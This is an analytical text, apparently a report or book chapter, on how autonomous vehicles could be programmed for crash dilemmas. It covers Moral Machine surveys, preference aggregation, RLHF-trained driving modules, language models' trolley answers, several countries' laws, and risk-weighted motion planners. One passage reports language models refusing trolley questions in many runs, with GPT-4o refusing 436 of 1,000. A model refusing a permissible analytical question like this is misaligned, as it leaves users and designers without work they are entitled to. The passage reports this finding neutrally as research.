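Noothigattu and colleagues proved that the choice of voting rule hardly matters in this system. In their model, the outcome with the highest score is a winner under any rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike and never penalises an option for gaining support. Most familiar voting rules meet these conditions. The proof is sound, but the summarising step has already removed much of the disagreement. When supporters of three value standards voted on the three manoeuvres in the earlier example, each manoeuvre lost to another. A model that gives every outcome one average score cannot produce such a cycle, because the scores rank the outcomes from highest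 to lowest.

Averaging voters' weights can also give a minority less than its share of the decisions. Suppose 30 per cent of voters have one set of weights and 70 per cent have another, equally strong and unrelated to the first. If dilemmas vary evenly in every direction, the average gives the minority's answer in about 26 per cent of the cases where the two groups disagree. If the two sets of weights are strongly opposed (at an angle of 150 degrees), the figure falls to about 13 per cent. The title of *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) refers to this danger.

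In 3,000 test dilemmas, the summary picked the same winner as a vote among the individual models 98.2 per cent of the time with two options, and 95.1 per cent with ten. Little is therefore lost in averaging, but the individual models may themselves be inaccurate, because each visitor made only about 14 choices and the model has 23 weights to estimate. Noothigattu and colleagues accept that this may be too few choices and point to later work that pools information across voters. They also expect errors by careless or badly informed visitors to cancel out, which would happen only if the errors are not all biased in the same direction.

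The features limit the system more than the statistics do. They include gender and profession, which Noothigattu and colleagues consider contentious, but no probabilities or degrees of injury. The system would represent the three manoeuvres as four dead pedestrians, one dead pedestrian and one dead passenger. It could not take into account that braking gives each of the four a 75 per cent chance of surviving. The team intended the system only for cases in which every technical way out has failed and the law gives no answer, but those cases also involve probabilities.

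### How the question shapes the answer

Moral Machine visitors had to choose which group would die and could not ask the car to ignore who people were. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested whether this mattered with 2,352 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants had to choose, for example, between a car that kills men to save women and a car that does the reverse. The others could also choose a car that treats both equally.

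The forced choices reproduced the Moral Machine's results, with 87.7 per cent saving women. When people could choose equal treatment, 97.9 per cent did so for gender and about 80 per cent for age. Equal treatment was the most common answer for every factor except the number of lives. In another of Bigman and Gray's studies, 89.9 per cent of 993 Americans preferred a car that considers only features of the situation, such as the number of people, to one that also considers age, gender and status.

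In a reply printed with the comment, Awad and colleagues point out that the first two options contained the word "kill" and the third did not, and suggest that fewer people would have chosen a car that "indiscriminately" kills children and elderly people. Bigman and Gray had anticipated part of this objection in a further study, where they reworded the third option so that the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose it for gender (92.6 per cent), fitness (88.8 per cent) and status (84.7 per cent), but support fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. On the question about crossing illegally, a narrow majority (53.1 per cent) now preferred to spare people who obeyed the law.

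Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data. After the 13 dilemmas, visitors could move a slider for each factor to show how much it should count, with equal treatment in the middle. Among the 585,531 people who moved at least one slider, equal treatment was the most common position for gender, fitness and social status. Yet the same people had favoured executives over homeless people in the dilemmas. Most still wanted to favour the young. The evidence on age is weaker than it looks, because each slider started at an estimate based on the visitor's forced choices in the dilemmas. The researchers got similar results when they counted only the people who had moved each slider, but the starting point can still influence those people.

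Public support for saving more lives therefore holds when the method changes, but support for favouring rich or fit people does not, and the role of age remains disputed. Even the preference for saving more lives depends on the perspective from which people judge. In *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021) asked people to judge as a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer. Respondents tended to protect themselves, even when another action would clearly save more people, although this tendency weakened as the number of lives at stake grew.

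The certainty of the outcomes also matters. Awad and colleagues told visitors to the Moral Machine exactly who would die, and concede that no real car could know this. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* describes a survey in which the outcomes were risky or uncertain. Respondents preferred the car to stay in its lane and make an emergency stop, whether or not this led to the best result overall. Many engineers recommend this manoeuvre as the default, but the Moral Machine did not offer it. A planner built from the Moral Machine's answers could therefore swerve in cases where people who had thought about the risks would want it to brake.

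### Whether opinion can justify a rule

The philosophers John Harris, Hubert Etienne and Paul Dumouchel object that popular support does not justify a rule, however well researchers measure it. Hume's gap between facts and norms applies here too. The step from "most people would spare the child" to "the car should spare the child" needs the premise that cars should do what most people prefer. The Moral Machine researchers did not ask participants whether they accepted that premise.

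Awad and colleagues write that the public's preferences "should not necessarily be the primary arbiter of ethical policy". For example, they say a government may give children no priority, as German guidelines do by rejecting distinctions based on age, but should be ready to explain that choice when a car kills a child. This is a good defence of conducting a survey, but it is harder to reconcile with the article's closing hope that machines will "unerringly follow these moral preferences", or with the voting system that three of the same researchers helped to build, which turns preferences directly into decisions.

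Defenders of the voting system can offer better reasons for the missing premise, one of which is that opinion is evidence of what is right. Noothigattu and colleagues quote a suggestion by Vincent Conitzer and others that individual moral mistakes may cancel out when many people's views are combined. This works if people judge independently and are right slightly more often than not. If each of a million voters had a 51 per cent chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, the majority would almost certainly be right, but if each had a 49 per cent chance, it would almost certainly be wrong. Nobody can tell which case applies without another way to identify the right answer, and the bias against homeless characters suggests that at least some mistakes are shared.

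Another reason is consent. People who will bear a risk should have a say in how a car distributes it, even if they have no special insight. But visitors to a website did not know that their clicks might count as votes, did not hear any arguments first, and did not represent the people who would share the road with the car. Consent is therefore a better reason for a political procedure with proper notice and representation than for using the clicks. A third, more modest reason is public acceptance. A good rule saves nobody if people refuse to use the cars, so a designer needs to know what people will tolerate. Bonnefon and colleagues asked people both what they would buy and what they thought was moral, and the first question is more useful for this purpose.

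In 2025, Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair defended a position between ignoring survey data and obeying it. Other researchers take similar positions. *Goodness behind a wheel* describes a "hybrid" method that combines ordinary people's intuitions with expert judgement. According to *How does the method change what we measure?*, surveys of this kind can show where intuitions conflict with moral theories and supply starting values for a formal model, but they are not meant as a blueprint for cars.

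*Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* shows one way to filter opinion through theory. It takes 51,122 Moral Machine visitors who had answered all 13 dilemmas and counts how often each one followed or broke the principles of several ethical theories. It leaves out gender, fitness and social status because none of the theories treats them as relevant. A designer could use profiles like these to decide how much weight to give each theory. The filter would keep a prejudice against poor people out of the cost function, but the values would come partly from whoever chose the theories and translated them into scoring rules.

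The middle position is the most defensible use of surveys. It requires the designer to state which preferences to discard and why, and to defend those reasons, like any other value standard, without relying on the survey.

### Training a driving module on two people's preferences

Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *The Ethical Decision Head*, skip the explicit voting rule and train software directly on people's preferences. They use reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that companies also use to train chatbots. People look at two possible actions and pick the more ethical one. A reward model learns to predict their choices, and the driving policy then learns to choose actions that the reward model scores highly. If R(A) and R(B) are the scores, the model's probability that a person prefers A is

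1 ÷ (1 + e^(R(B) − R(A)))

The module is supposed to take over when braking can no longer prevent a collision. The team trained it on 160 invented scenarios and tested it on another 40. They made at least one substantial assumption at every stage.

| Stage | What the team did | Embedded assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Options | Allowed staying on course, swerving left and swerving right, and blocked braking | If braking cannot prevent a crash, slowing down is not worth considering |
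| Description | Reduced each scenario to 40 numbers, such as speeds and how many people are in each path | Nothing else about the case matters morally |
| "Utilitarian" label | Marked the action that hits the fewest pedestrians as correct | Harm to passengers does not count |
| "Kantian" label | Marked staying on course as correct in all 200 scenarios | Duty forbids every swerve, whatever is in the car's path |
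| Preferences | Asked two people from a college population who had not studied ethics | Two people's intuitions can stand in for human values |
| Reward | Gave 70 per cent of the weight to learned preferences and 30 per cent to built-in safety rewards | Safety and approval can be traded at a fixed rate |
| Score | Counted how often the policy matched the labels | The labels give the right answer |

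Several of these are hard to defend. Braking can make a collision survivable even when it cannot prevent one. The "Kantian" label is meant to express the duty not to use people merely as a means. But a car that swerves and hits a bystander does not use the bystander, because the swerve would have worked as well if the bystander had been elsewhere. The duty-based rule that Lindner and colleagues coded for their planning program permitted turning the trolley. Mbrice and colleagues recognise that a program can satisfy their version without using any information about the scenario, and treat it only as a check that the training works.

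The "utilitarian" version matched the labels in 17 of the 40 test scenarios, or 42.5 per cent. A program that always swerved left would have matched 50 per cent of the full set. When the team trained the policy on the built-in rewards alone, without human feedback, accuracy peaked at 90.3 per cent. That figure cannot come from the same 40 scenarios, since 36 correct answers would be 90 per cent and 37 would be 92.5. The size of the gap between the two results is therefore uncertain.

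Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the raters rewarded self-sacrifice and inaction over saving the most people, and that the software accurately learned this preference. But the software may instead have learned accidental patterns in the raters' choices. The trained policy swerved right but never left, although swerving left was the most common correct action. Neither admiration for heroism nor dislike of causing harm would explain that difference. They also report that the reward model overfitted to the raters' choices, with the learned reward levelling off while performance by the "utilitarian" standard kept falling. The team acknowledges that two raters are too few to distinguish a general human tendency from individual quirks.

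The low score measures how far the raters' preferences, as the software learned them, differ from a rule that counts only pedestrians. Even if the training had worked perfectly, the score would not show that the software behaves badly.

### Asking a language model

A developer could also put dilemmas to a large language model, which is trained on an enormous amount of human writing. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) gave five leading models a simple case, the bystander at the switch, and all five answered that it is permissible to turn the trolley.

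Other tests found less stable answers. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) includes data from 1,000 runs of a trolley question on the older model GPT-4o, which answered yes 303 times and no 207 times, refused 436 times, and discussed the problem without committing itself 54 times. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) also reports frequent refusals in its first attempts to use Moral Machine dilemmas. A moving car has to do something, so a refusal would in practice trigger whatever default manoeuvre the designer had chosen.

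The language of the question can also change a model's answer. *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (2024) reports that models' choices in Moral Machine dilemmas differed from people's, sometimes very strongly, and that the same model's preferences varied between languages. *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024) introduces a dataset for comparing models with people from different countries and language groups. Even if a model matched each group perfectly, the designer would still have to decide which group a particular car should follow.

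Larger models come closer to the average human answer, but only large increases in size make much difference. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 model configurations on up to 10,000 dilemmas each. He calculated how much each of the nine Moral Machine factors influenced a model's choices, and measured the distance D between those nine numbers and the human ones. D shrinks roughly in proportion to S^(−0.10), where S is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). A model ten times larger is about 21 per cent closer to the human average, and halving the distance would take a model about 1,000 times larger. Models that reason at length before answering also came closer, especially the smaller ones.

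Takemoto describes a smaller distance from human preferences as better alignment and more reliable moral judgement. But those preferences include favouring executives over homeless people and fit people over overweight ones. A model that treated everyone equally would score worse on those factors than one that copied the bias, even though most Moral Machine visitors rejected favouritism by status when they could express their view with a slider.

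An AV's software works from camera images, and models may respond differently to a picture than to a description of the same case. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on the same dilemmas presented as text, as captions and as pictures in the style of a video game. Given text, LLaMA-3.2-90B chose to act about 10 per cent of the time when acting would kill ten people to save one, and about 60 per cent of the time when it would kill one to save ten. Given pictures, it acted in 30 to 35 per cent of cases, regardless of how many people would be killed or saved. LLaVA-v1.6-34B acted in about a tenth of cases when given text and in nearly all of them when given pictures. Gemini-2.5-flash was more consistent, and a larger version of one model did better than a smaller one. By late 2026 all six were well behind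 the leading models, so the size of the effect may be different in newer ones.

Yang and colleagues treat the loss of distinctions between social groups in the picture tests as another failure, although ignoring whether someone is rich or poor would be an improvement by the standard of Bigman and Gray's respondents. The models had not become impartial, however. In trolley cases that varied several characteristics at once, the influence of the characters' attributes on one model's decisions rose from 58 per cent with captions to 95 per cent with pictures. The influence of the number of lives fell from about 22 per cent to less than 5. The model had stopped responding to single labels such as "doctor" and reacted instead to combinations of features, which are harder for a designer to find and correct.

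Similar effects appear in ordinary driving decisions. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026) found that pedestrians' characteristics, including gender, ethnicity, age, disability, skin tone and economic status, influenced whether models stopped for them. One model, Qwen-2.5-VL, yielded more often to people with lighter skin, which matches research on human drivers in the United States. Most of the people Bigman and Gray surveyed wanted AVs to ignore gender, age and status, so software that learns from how people behave can break the rules people say they want.

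## Applying the standards that law already sets

Designers can draw value standards from law as well as from surveys, because legislators have already ruled out some answers. In Germany, for example, a car may not favour executives over homeless people, whatever survey respondents would choose. The law settles much less when the choice is between one life and several. A useful test is the invented case of the three manoeuvres, in which the car can brake and endanger four pedestrians, mount the pavement and endanger one person walking there, or hit the barrier and endanger its passenger.

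### Germany's rules on dilemmas

In 2016 Germany's transport minister appointed 14 experts to draw up ethical guidelines for automated driving. A former constitutional judge chaired the group, which included philosophers, lawyers, engineers, a bishop and managers from Daimler and Volkswagen. Their report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), contains 20 rules. Rule 7 gives human life "top priority", so a car must accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to people. Rule 9 prohibits any distinction based on personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. It also prohibits offsetting victims against one another, though general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable".

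The commission reconciles these statements by separating decisions about known people from decisions made in advance. In 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the armed forces shoot down hijacked passenger planes, because the state would have been using innocent people as mere instruments to save others. The commission thinks programming a car is different, since nobody yet knows who the victims will be. It compares this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but lowers everyone's risk beforehand. The commission says the argument works only if the programming reduces the risk to every road user "in equal measure". A rule that always protected the larger group would hardly meet that condition, because people who usually walk alone would gain less from it than people who walk in groups.

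The commission also refuses to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. But it says a different answer may be necessary if several people are already in imminent danger and all that matters is saving as many innocent lives as possible. Its members could not agree on this and recommended further study. Rule 9 does forbid people who help create traffic risks from sacrificing people who don't, which rules out the pavement option in the test case. The choice between braking and the barrier remains open. The commission rejects any duty on passengers to give up their lives, but it does not give them priority over other innocent people.

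Under Rule 8, no programmed response to a genuine dilemma can be beyond ethical question. A German driver who kills one person to save others acts unlawfully, but a court may excuse the driver because of the circumstances. The court judges after the event, and the commission sees no easy way to turn such judgements into general instructions. It also worries that a state that prescribed the "correct" choice would take a life-or-death decision away from the person in the car. That is a weak reason for the state to stay out, because a manufacturer that writes the instruction also takes the decision away from that person.

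Parliament made some of these principles binding in 2021. The Bundesregierung's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), required every AV to have an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If the car cannot avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, the system must consider how important each is, with human life as the "highest priority". If the car cannot avoid endangering one human life or another, the system must apply "no further weighting" based on personal characteristics. The enacted law contains the same three requirements.

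The law does not forbid counting the people in danger, because their number is not a personal characteristic. It does not clearly require counting either, because it does not define harm or explain how to add it up. If a designer takes "reduce harm" to mean minimising expected deaths, the car in the test case mounts the pavement, which the commission's Rule 9 forbids. The provision contains no equivalent ban on sacrificing uninvolved people, but a court might still derive one from the constitutional guarantees of human dignity and life. The bill's explanatory memorandum states that any rule on dilemmas must respect those guarantees.

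The government left this open, reasoning that no law can list every dilemma and that a general framework for programmers is therefore more suitable. This explains why parliament did not regulate individual cases, but not why it set no general rule for weighing one life against several, which would not have required a list. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation* (2025) finds "ambiguous or even contradictory" wording in the German legislation and concludes that it creates significant legal uncertainty for developers.

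The law also requires a human technical supervisor, who can switch the vehicle off or approve an unusual manoeuvre from a distance. The supervisor does not have to watch the vehicle continuously, and the memorandum leaves sudden events to the vehicle, so the software still has to handle a dilemma case. These provisions, which allow AVs to operate only in areas that the authorities have approved, were still in force in May 2026, according to *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a paper from the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages).

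### Rules elsewhere

Other governments regulate AVs in very different ways, and few of their rules mention dilemmas.

| Jurisdiction | Main text | Position in 2026 | Bearing on a dilemma case |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 | In force; allowed approval only in small series as of May | No weighting by personal characteristics; no ranking of people outside the car below its passengers |
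| United Nations | Regulation 157 on lane-keeping systems | In force; a broader regulation was nearing completion | Sets conditions for swerving |
| Britain | Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Passed; government target for the full scheme is late 2027 | Sets an overall safety standard |
| China | Ethics guidelines for driving automation, 2025 | Guidance for developers | General ethical principles |
| United States | Federal vehicle standards and state traffic laws | No comprehensive federal law on AV driving when Congress returned to the subject in 2026 | General traffic duties, which vary by state |

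The EU regulation goes further than German law by addressing the conflict between passengers and everyone else. Renda (2018) recounts in *Ethics, algorithms and self-driving cars* that Mercedes announced its cars would put their occupants before pedestrians, and that the German transport ministry replied that planned rules would make this illegal. The company said the press had misquoted its manager. Under the EU rule, a designer cannot reject the barrier merely because the passenger would bear the risk. The designer may still give everyone equal weight and minimise expected deaths, which means choosing the pavement, or put people outside the car first, which means choosing the barrier.

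The EU limits small series to 1,500 vehicles. *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) explains that approval also depends on whether the vehicle obeys local traffic rules. A manufacturer therefore cannot treat the ban on weighting as a complete specification, even for the EU.

UN Regulation 157 covers cars that drive themselves within a lane on motorways and similar roads. Hölzer lists its three conditions for swerving to avoid a crash. The swerve must be at least as safe as braking for the occupants and other road users, must not cause a collision with another road user in the car's predicted path, and must not force a vehicle in the next lane to brake unmanageably hard. The test case would normally fall outside the regulation because it involves people on foot, but it shows how much the wording matters. Swerving onto the pavement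 would fail the collision condition. Swerving into the barrier is "at least as safe" as braking if one adds up everyone's risk, with 0.6 expected deaths against 1.0, but not if the occupants' safety counts separately.

Hölzer argues that the UN and German rules both aim to minimise harm and require the car to predict the result of a swerve. Even when the car can do so, the two texts may lead to different manoeuvres, because only the UN regulation expressly forbids a swerve that causes a new collision. The broader UN regulation requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. According to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation*, existing UN and EU rules define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. That standard can keep a dangerous vehicle off the road, but it does not determine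 who should bear the remaining risk.

Britain's Act has the same limitation. Ministers must publish a statement of safety principles aimed at making AVs at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The Act also defines travelling "legally" as travelling with "an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction". These standards apply to a vehicle's driving as a whole, so two fleets could meet them equally well even if one always braked in the test case and the other always hit the barrier. The comparison with careful drivers gives little guidance on the choice itself, since two such drivers might react differently. The safety principles could address dilemmas directly, but the Act does not require them to.

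The ethics guidelines that China's Ministry of Science and Technology published in July 2025 advise developers during research and design, but a vehicle still needs official permission to use public roads. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes China's approach as more top-down than that of the United States or Europe, with the government setting up pilot zones for AVs. Officials can attach conditions to each zone, so a developer cannot tell from the guidelines alone how a car must behave there.

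In the United States, the federal government has traditionally regulated the vehicle and the states have regulated the driver, according to ACC Docket, a magazine for company lawyers. This division blurs when the vehicle drives itself. In its 2016 guidance, the federal government recognised that protecting one person may endanger another, and recommended that developers design their algorithms for such conflicts "transparently", with input from regulators and road users. It dropped the section on ethics from the 2017 version. Renda points out that having no specific rule also amounts to a rule, as the federal agency had acknowledged.

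### A standard based on the duty of care

D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022), a team from Ford and Stanford University, think that American developers already have the standard they need. In *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles*, they treat traffic law and the court decisions around it as a social contract. In their view, a car fulfils its ethical obligations if it meets the duty of care it owes to each road user, even if it does not produce the best overall outcome.

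Their highest principle is that an AV may not resolve a conflict with one road user by violating its duty to another. Within that limit, the car may break a traffic rule if this is necessary to avoid an imminent collision and obeying the rule would cause greater harm. Otherwise, it must follow explicit rules, such as speed limits. Where the law calls for judgement, for example by requiring drivers to stay in their lane "as nearly as practicable", the car may choose a manoeuvre that keeps traffic moving if the risk is reasonable.

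The permission to break rules comes from the necessity defence, which lets a defendant admit breaking the law but argue that there was no reasonable alternative. Florida's jury instructions require a real and imminent danger that the defendant did not intentionally cause, and the harm avoided must outweigh the harm done. Texas's highest criminal court similarly held that drivers commit no offence by leaving their lane if this is a prudent way to avoid a fallen branch or a cyclist who has strayed.

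To apply these principles, the motion planner draws two zones around the car. The duty-of-care envelope is the minimum distance the car must keep from others, given its speed, its grip and what other people can reasonably be expected to do. Inside it, the collision envelope lies at or just beyond the car's surface. The planner classes anyone it predicts will enter either zone as an "imminent hazard". If a collision is imminent, the car may cross a double yellow line to avoid it, provided nobody else comes inside the duty-of-care envelope and the car can return to legal driving or reach a safe state afterwards.

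D'Amato and colleagues test this on a pedestrian who suddenly steps out in front of an AV on a two-lane road. If the other lane is empty, the car crosses the line and misses the pedestrian. If someone is coming the other way, the car stays in its lane and brakes as hard as it can, even though it will hit the pedestrian, because the other road user was not part of the emergency.

This answer is clear and predictable, and a planner can apply it without comparing the value of lives. But it relies on a stricter reading of the duty of care than the law requires. The necessity defence weighs the harm avoided against the harm caused, whereas D'Amato and colleagues count any collision as harm, regardless of severity. If the AV could save the pedestrian's life by clipping an oncoming lorry's mirror at low speed, their principles would forbid the swerve, even though a jury might well find it necessary.

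The treatment of property is less clear. One general requirement keeps objects as well as road users out of the duty-of-care envelope. Taken literally, it would stop a car from scraping an empty parked van to save a child. Some of the more detailed requirements mention only other road users, so this result may be unintended. German law supports the opposite result, since it puts human life above property.

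In the three-manoeuvre test case, the principles rule out steering onto the pavement. They seem to rule out steering into the barrier too, because hitting it is a collision. The car therefore brakes, and would do so even with forty pedestrians in the lane. The passenger's interests do not directly affect this result, because zones drawn around the car cannot represent a duty to the people inside it.

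The approach also does not resolve conflicts between duties to people who are already in danger. If two pedestrians step out at once and the car can miss only one, both are imminent hazards, so the rule against drawing in outsiders applies to neither. The planner must use all its braking and steering to mitigate the collision, but it has no rule for choosing whom to hit.

D'Amato and colleagues cite Thomson's 1985 article in support, because she held that rights can outweigh the benefit to a larger number. But in the same article she allowed the bystander to turn the trolley, so her view supports a ban on using people as buffers more strongly than a ban on every swerve that endangers someone new. D'Amato and colleagues see "no need for new laws or endless philosophical debate", but a strict duty of care is one side of that debate, and a legislature could reasonably choose the other.

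### Who documents the choice and answers for it

Under the German bill, the manufacturer must assess the vehicle's risks and show the Federal Motor Transport Authority how it did so. It must also make a binding declaration that the vehicle meets the legal requirements, including those on dilemmas. The vehicle's keeper, usually the company that operates it, must store data about accidents, near-accidents and unplanned swerves, and hand them over if the authority needs them. The listed data include speed, acceleration, position and software version, but do not expressly include the people the car detected or the paths it rejected. Without those records, an investigator could work out what the car did but not its alternatives.

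An injured person in Germany can claim compensation from the vehicle's keeper without proving fault. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages consider victims well protected and see how to divide responsibility between insurers and manufacturers as the main unsolved problem. A manufacturer is liable for design defects, and a court could treat a badly chosen crash rule as one. New EU rules on product liability, which apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, expressly cover software.

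The Ethics Commission compares crash software to an airbag. If an airbag malfunctions and kills someone, the death is a wrong, but the manufacturer is not liable if it took every reasonable precaution. The comparison suits a sensor failure better than a deliberate rule, because a car that mounts the pavement to minimise expected deaths has worked as its designers intended. They would have to defend the rule itself as well as the care they took in building the car.

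Criminal law makes it harder to hold a company responsible. In *Regulating driving automation in the European Union*, Gless and Ligeti (2023) note that Germany and several other countries reject criminal liability for corporations because they base guilt on the individual. Prosecutors there would have to identify a guilty person among the many who chose the rule, wrote the code and approved the release. Britain's Act makes a company responsible for how each authorised vehicle drives, and makes it a crime to withhold important safety information from the regulator. In California, a law that took effect in July 2026 lets police send the manufacturer a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. Both laws make it easier to find someone who must explain the car's behaviour, but neither establishes whether the company chose the right rule for a dilemma.

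A written record made before any crash would help more. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation* recommends wording laws so that developers "diligently document the rationale" for trade-offs between people's needs and values. The Ethics Commission also wanted the guidance for programming AVs to be public and reviewed by an independent body. For the test case, a useful record would state which manoeuvre the car should choose, why the designers rejected the other two, and who approved the decision. A regulator could then challenge the reasons before anyone is hurt.

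### Assumptions in the legal rules

The German ban on weighting by personal characteristics assumes that ignoring those characteristics is neutral. It prevents a designer from valuing a young person's life above an old person's, but age also affects how likely someone is to survive a crash. If a planner uses age to predict injuries, it will tend to steer away from older people, and a court might call that weighting. If it ignores age, it will underestimate their injuries, so a rule that treats everyone alike can still leave some groups at greater risk. The provision does not distinguish between using a characteristic to value a life and using it to predict an injury.

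The duty-of-care approach assumes that traffic law already divides responsibility fairly. A pedestrian who crosses in the wrong place may be reckless, a small child, or someone whose nearest crossing is a kilometre away. D'Amato and colleagues' planner would treat all three as imminent hazards and give priority to people outside the emergency. Britain's comparison with careful human drivers assumes instead that an AV is acceptable if it is safe enough overall. A fleet could meet that standard by greatly reducing the risk to passengers while only slightly reducing the risk to cyclists.

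Even the rule that people come before property depends on the assumption that hitting property will injure fewer people than hitting a person. The Ethics Commission gives the examples of a collision that causes an oil spill from a road tanker and one that cuts off a city's electricity. Either could injure more people than the car spared by hitting property. The commission kept the simple rule because it is technically feasible and should reduce harm in most cases. A designer who adopts it for the same reason should record that it is an approximation and check whether tankers and power equipment are common where the car will drive.

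## Writing the standard into the motion planner

A motion planner cannot apply a phrase such as "reduce harm" until someone turns it into numbers. One way is to estimate the risk each candidate path poses to each person nearby and include those risks in the cost function alongside comfort and progress.

### Risk as a cost

Geisslinger, Poszler and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Driving Ethics*, define the risk to a person as

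R = p × H

where p is the probability of a collision and H is the harm it would do, on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding up R for everyone gives the expected harm. The planner cannot insist on zero risk, because the car would then never move. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem.

Suppose an AV on a British road passes between a cyclist on its left and a lorry on its right. It can keep to position L, nearer the cyclist, or position R, nearer the lorry. The figures below are invented and give the chance of serious injury per million passes.

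| Position | Cyclist | Occupant | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| R | 1 | 3 | 4 |

A planner that adds the risks with equal weight picks L. If it multiplies the cyclist's risk by a weight w, the total is 2w + 1 for L and w + 3 for R, so it picks R when w is above 2. Over a million passes, choosing R over L would prevent one serious injury to a cyclist and cause two to occupants.

A designer might defend such a weight by saying that the cyclist brings little danger to the road and gains nothing from the AV's trip. An occupant could reply that their own injuries would then count for less than half as much as the cyclist's. *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* reports a representative German survey in which people were willing to take some risk themselves to benefit other road users. That supports giving the cyclist extra weight, but not necessarily a weight above 2.

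Commercial pressure works the other way. Geisslinger and colleagues point to a 2014 Google patent that describes how a car might position itself in its lane to minimise its own risk. They compare this with bull bars, the metal frames on the front of some cars, which the European Union banned because they endangered pedestrians and cyclists. A weight in the software is much harder for an inspector to find than a bull bar.

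The weight on progress also affects when the car passes. Suppose the planner assigns a penalty of a million points to a serious injury and one point to each second of delay. Passing in position L carries a penalty of 3 points, so the car will wait behind the cyclist for two seconds but not for five (assuming that waiting carries no risk). These weights treat one serious injury as equivalent to a million seconds of delay, or about 11.6 days. Any cost function that adds risk to delay contains a trade-off of this kind, though few designers would write this one into a specification.

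### A planner with four principles

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) turned the approach into open-source software in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*. Their planner calculates the risk that each candidate path poses to every detected road user. It sorts the paths by whether they meet requirements such as a maximum acceptable risk and scores only those in the best available category. If no path meets all the requirements, the planner compares the paths on risk alone, ignoring comfort and progress.

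To estimate harm, the planner first calculates how much a collision would change each party's velocity, which depends on their masses. If a 1,500 kg car hits a cyclist who weighs 90 kg with the bicycle, the cyclist undergoes about 94 per cent of the change and the car about 6 per cent. A curve fitted to American crash records then converts the change into H, the probability of at least one injury of grade 3 or higher on a medical scale that runs to 6. The model leaves out age, gender and property damage. Geisslinger and colleagues did not want to judge whether death is worse than a lifelong disability, but using H is itself a judgement because it counts a death and a survivable grade 3 injury equally.

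The risk part of the cost function combines four principles. Three of them can give strange results if a planner uses them alone.

| Principle | What the term measures | A strange result |
|---|---|---|
| Total risk | The average of everyone's risks | Gives one person a risk of 0.5 and another none, instead of 0.3 each |
| Equality | The average difference between two people's risks | Kills two people for certain instead of giving one a tiny chance of a slight injury |
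| Worst-off person | The greatest harm anyone could suffer, whatever its probability | Injures a whole crowd almost fatally to avoid a 1 per cent chance of one death |
| Responsibility | A deduction for risks to people who helped create the danger | (not used alone) |

The 2021 paper applied the first three terms to a trolley case in which the car will certainly kill either one person or five. The equality and worst-off terms tie, so any positive weight on total risk sends the car towards the one. If each of the five would suffer a harm of only 0.2, total risk ties instead, and the other two terms send the car towards the five. Geisslinger and colleagues did not distinguish between staying on course and turning, reasoning that a car has no preset track. Their formula therefore also has no separate protection for uninvolved people. In the earlier three-manoeuvre case, using only the total-risk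 term would send the car onto the pavement.

Some moral choices are easy to miss because they are made in the arithmetic. The total-risk term averages risk across road users to stay on the same scale however many are present, but this gives each person less weight as the car detects more people. An extra one-in-a-million risk to the cyclist adds 0.5 in a million to the average of two road users, but only 0.05 in a million to the average of twenty. The penalty for delay does not shrink in the same way, so the car could be more likely to squeeze past a cyclist in a busy street than in an empty one, even at the same risk.

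The responsibility term needs a way to assign fault. The planner works out the area that each road user can physically and legally reach, and holds a person responsible for a possible collision outside their own area. It also assigns a little responsibility to every motor vehicle because of its mass. In the cyclist example, if only total risk counts, the car would choose R only when the deduction for the occupant exceeded 50 per cent. Geisslinger and colleagues accept that the method cannot distinguish a careless pedestrian from one running for their life.

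The deduction must never make it worthwhile to endanger the person at fault. The 2022 paper states this aim, but its printed formulas divide the total risk by the number of road users without dividing the deduction. With two people and a deduction of 60 per cent, the person at fault would count for 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1 times their risk in these two terms, so a path that endangered them more would score better. Geisslinger's doctoral dissertation, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), divides both by the number of road users, so the weight becomes 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, as intended. A reviewer who read only the description of the principle would have missed this difference.

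### Choosing the weights

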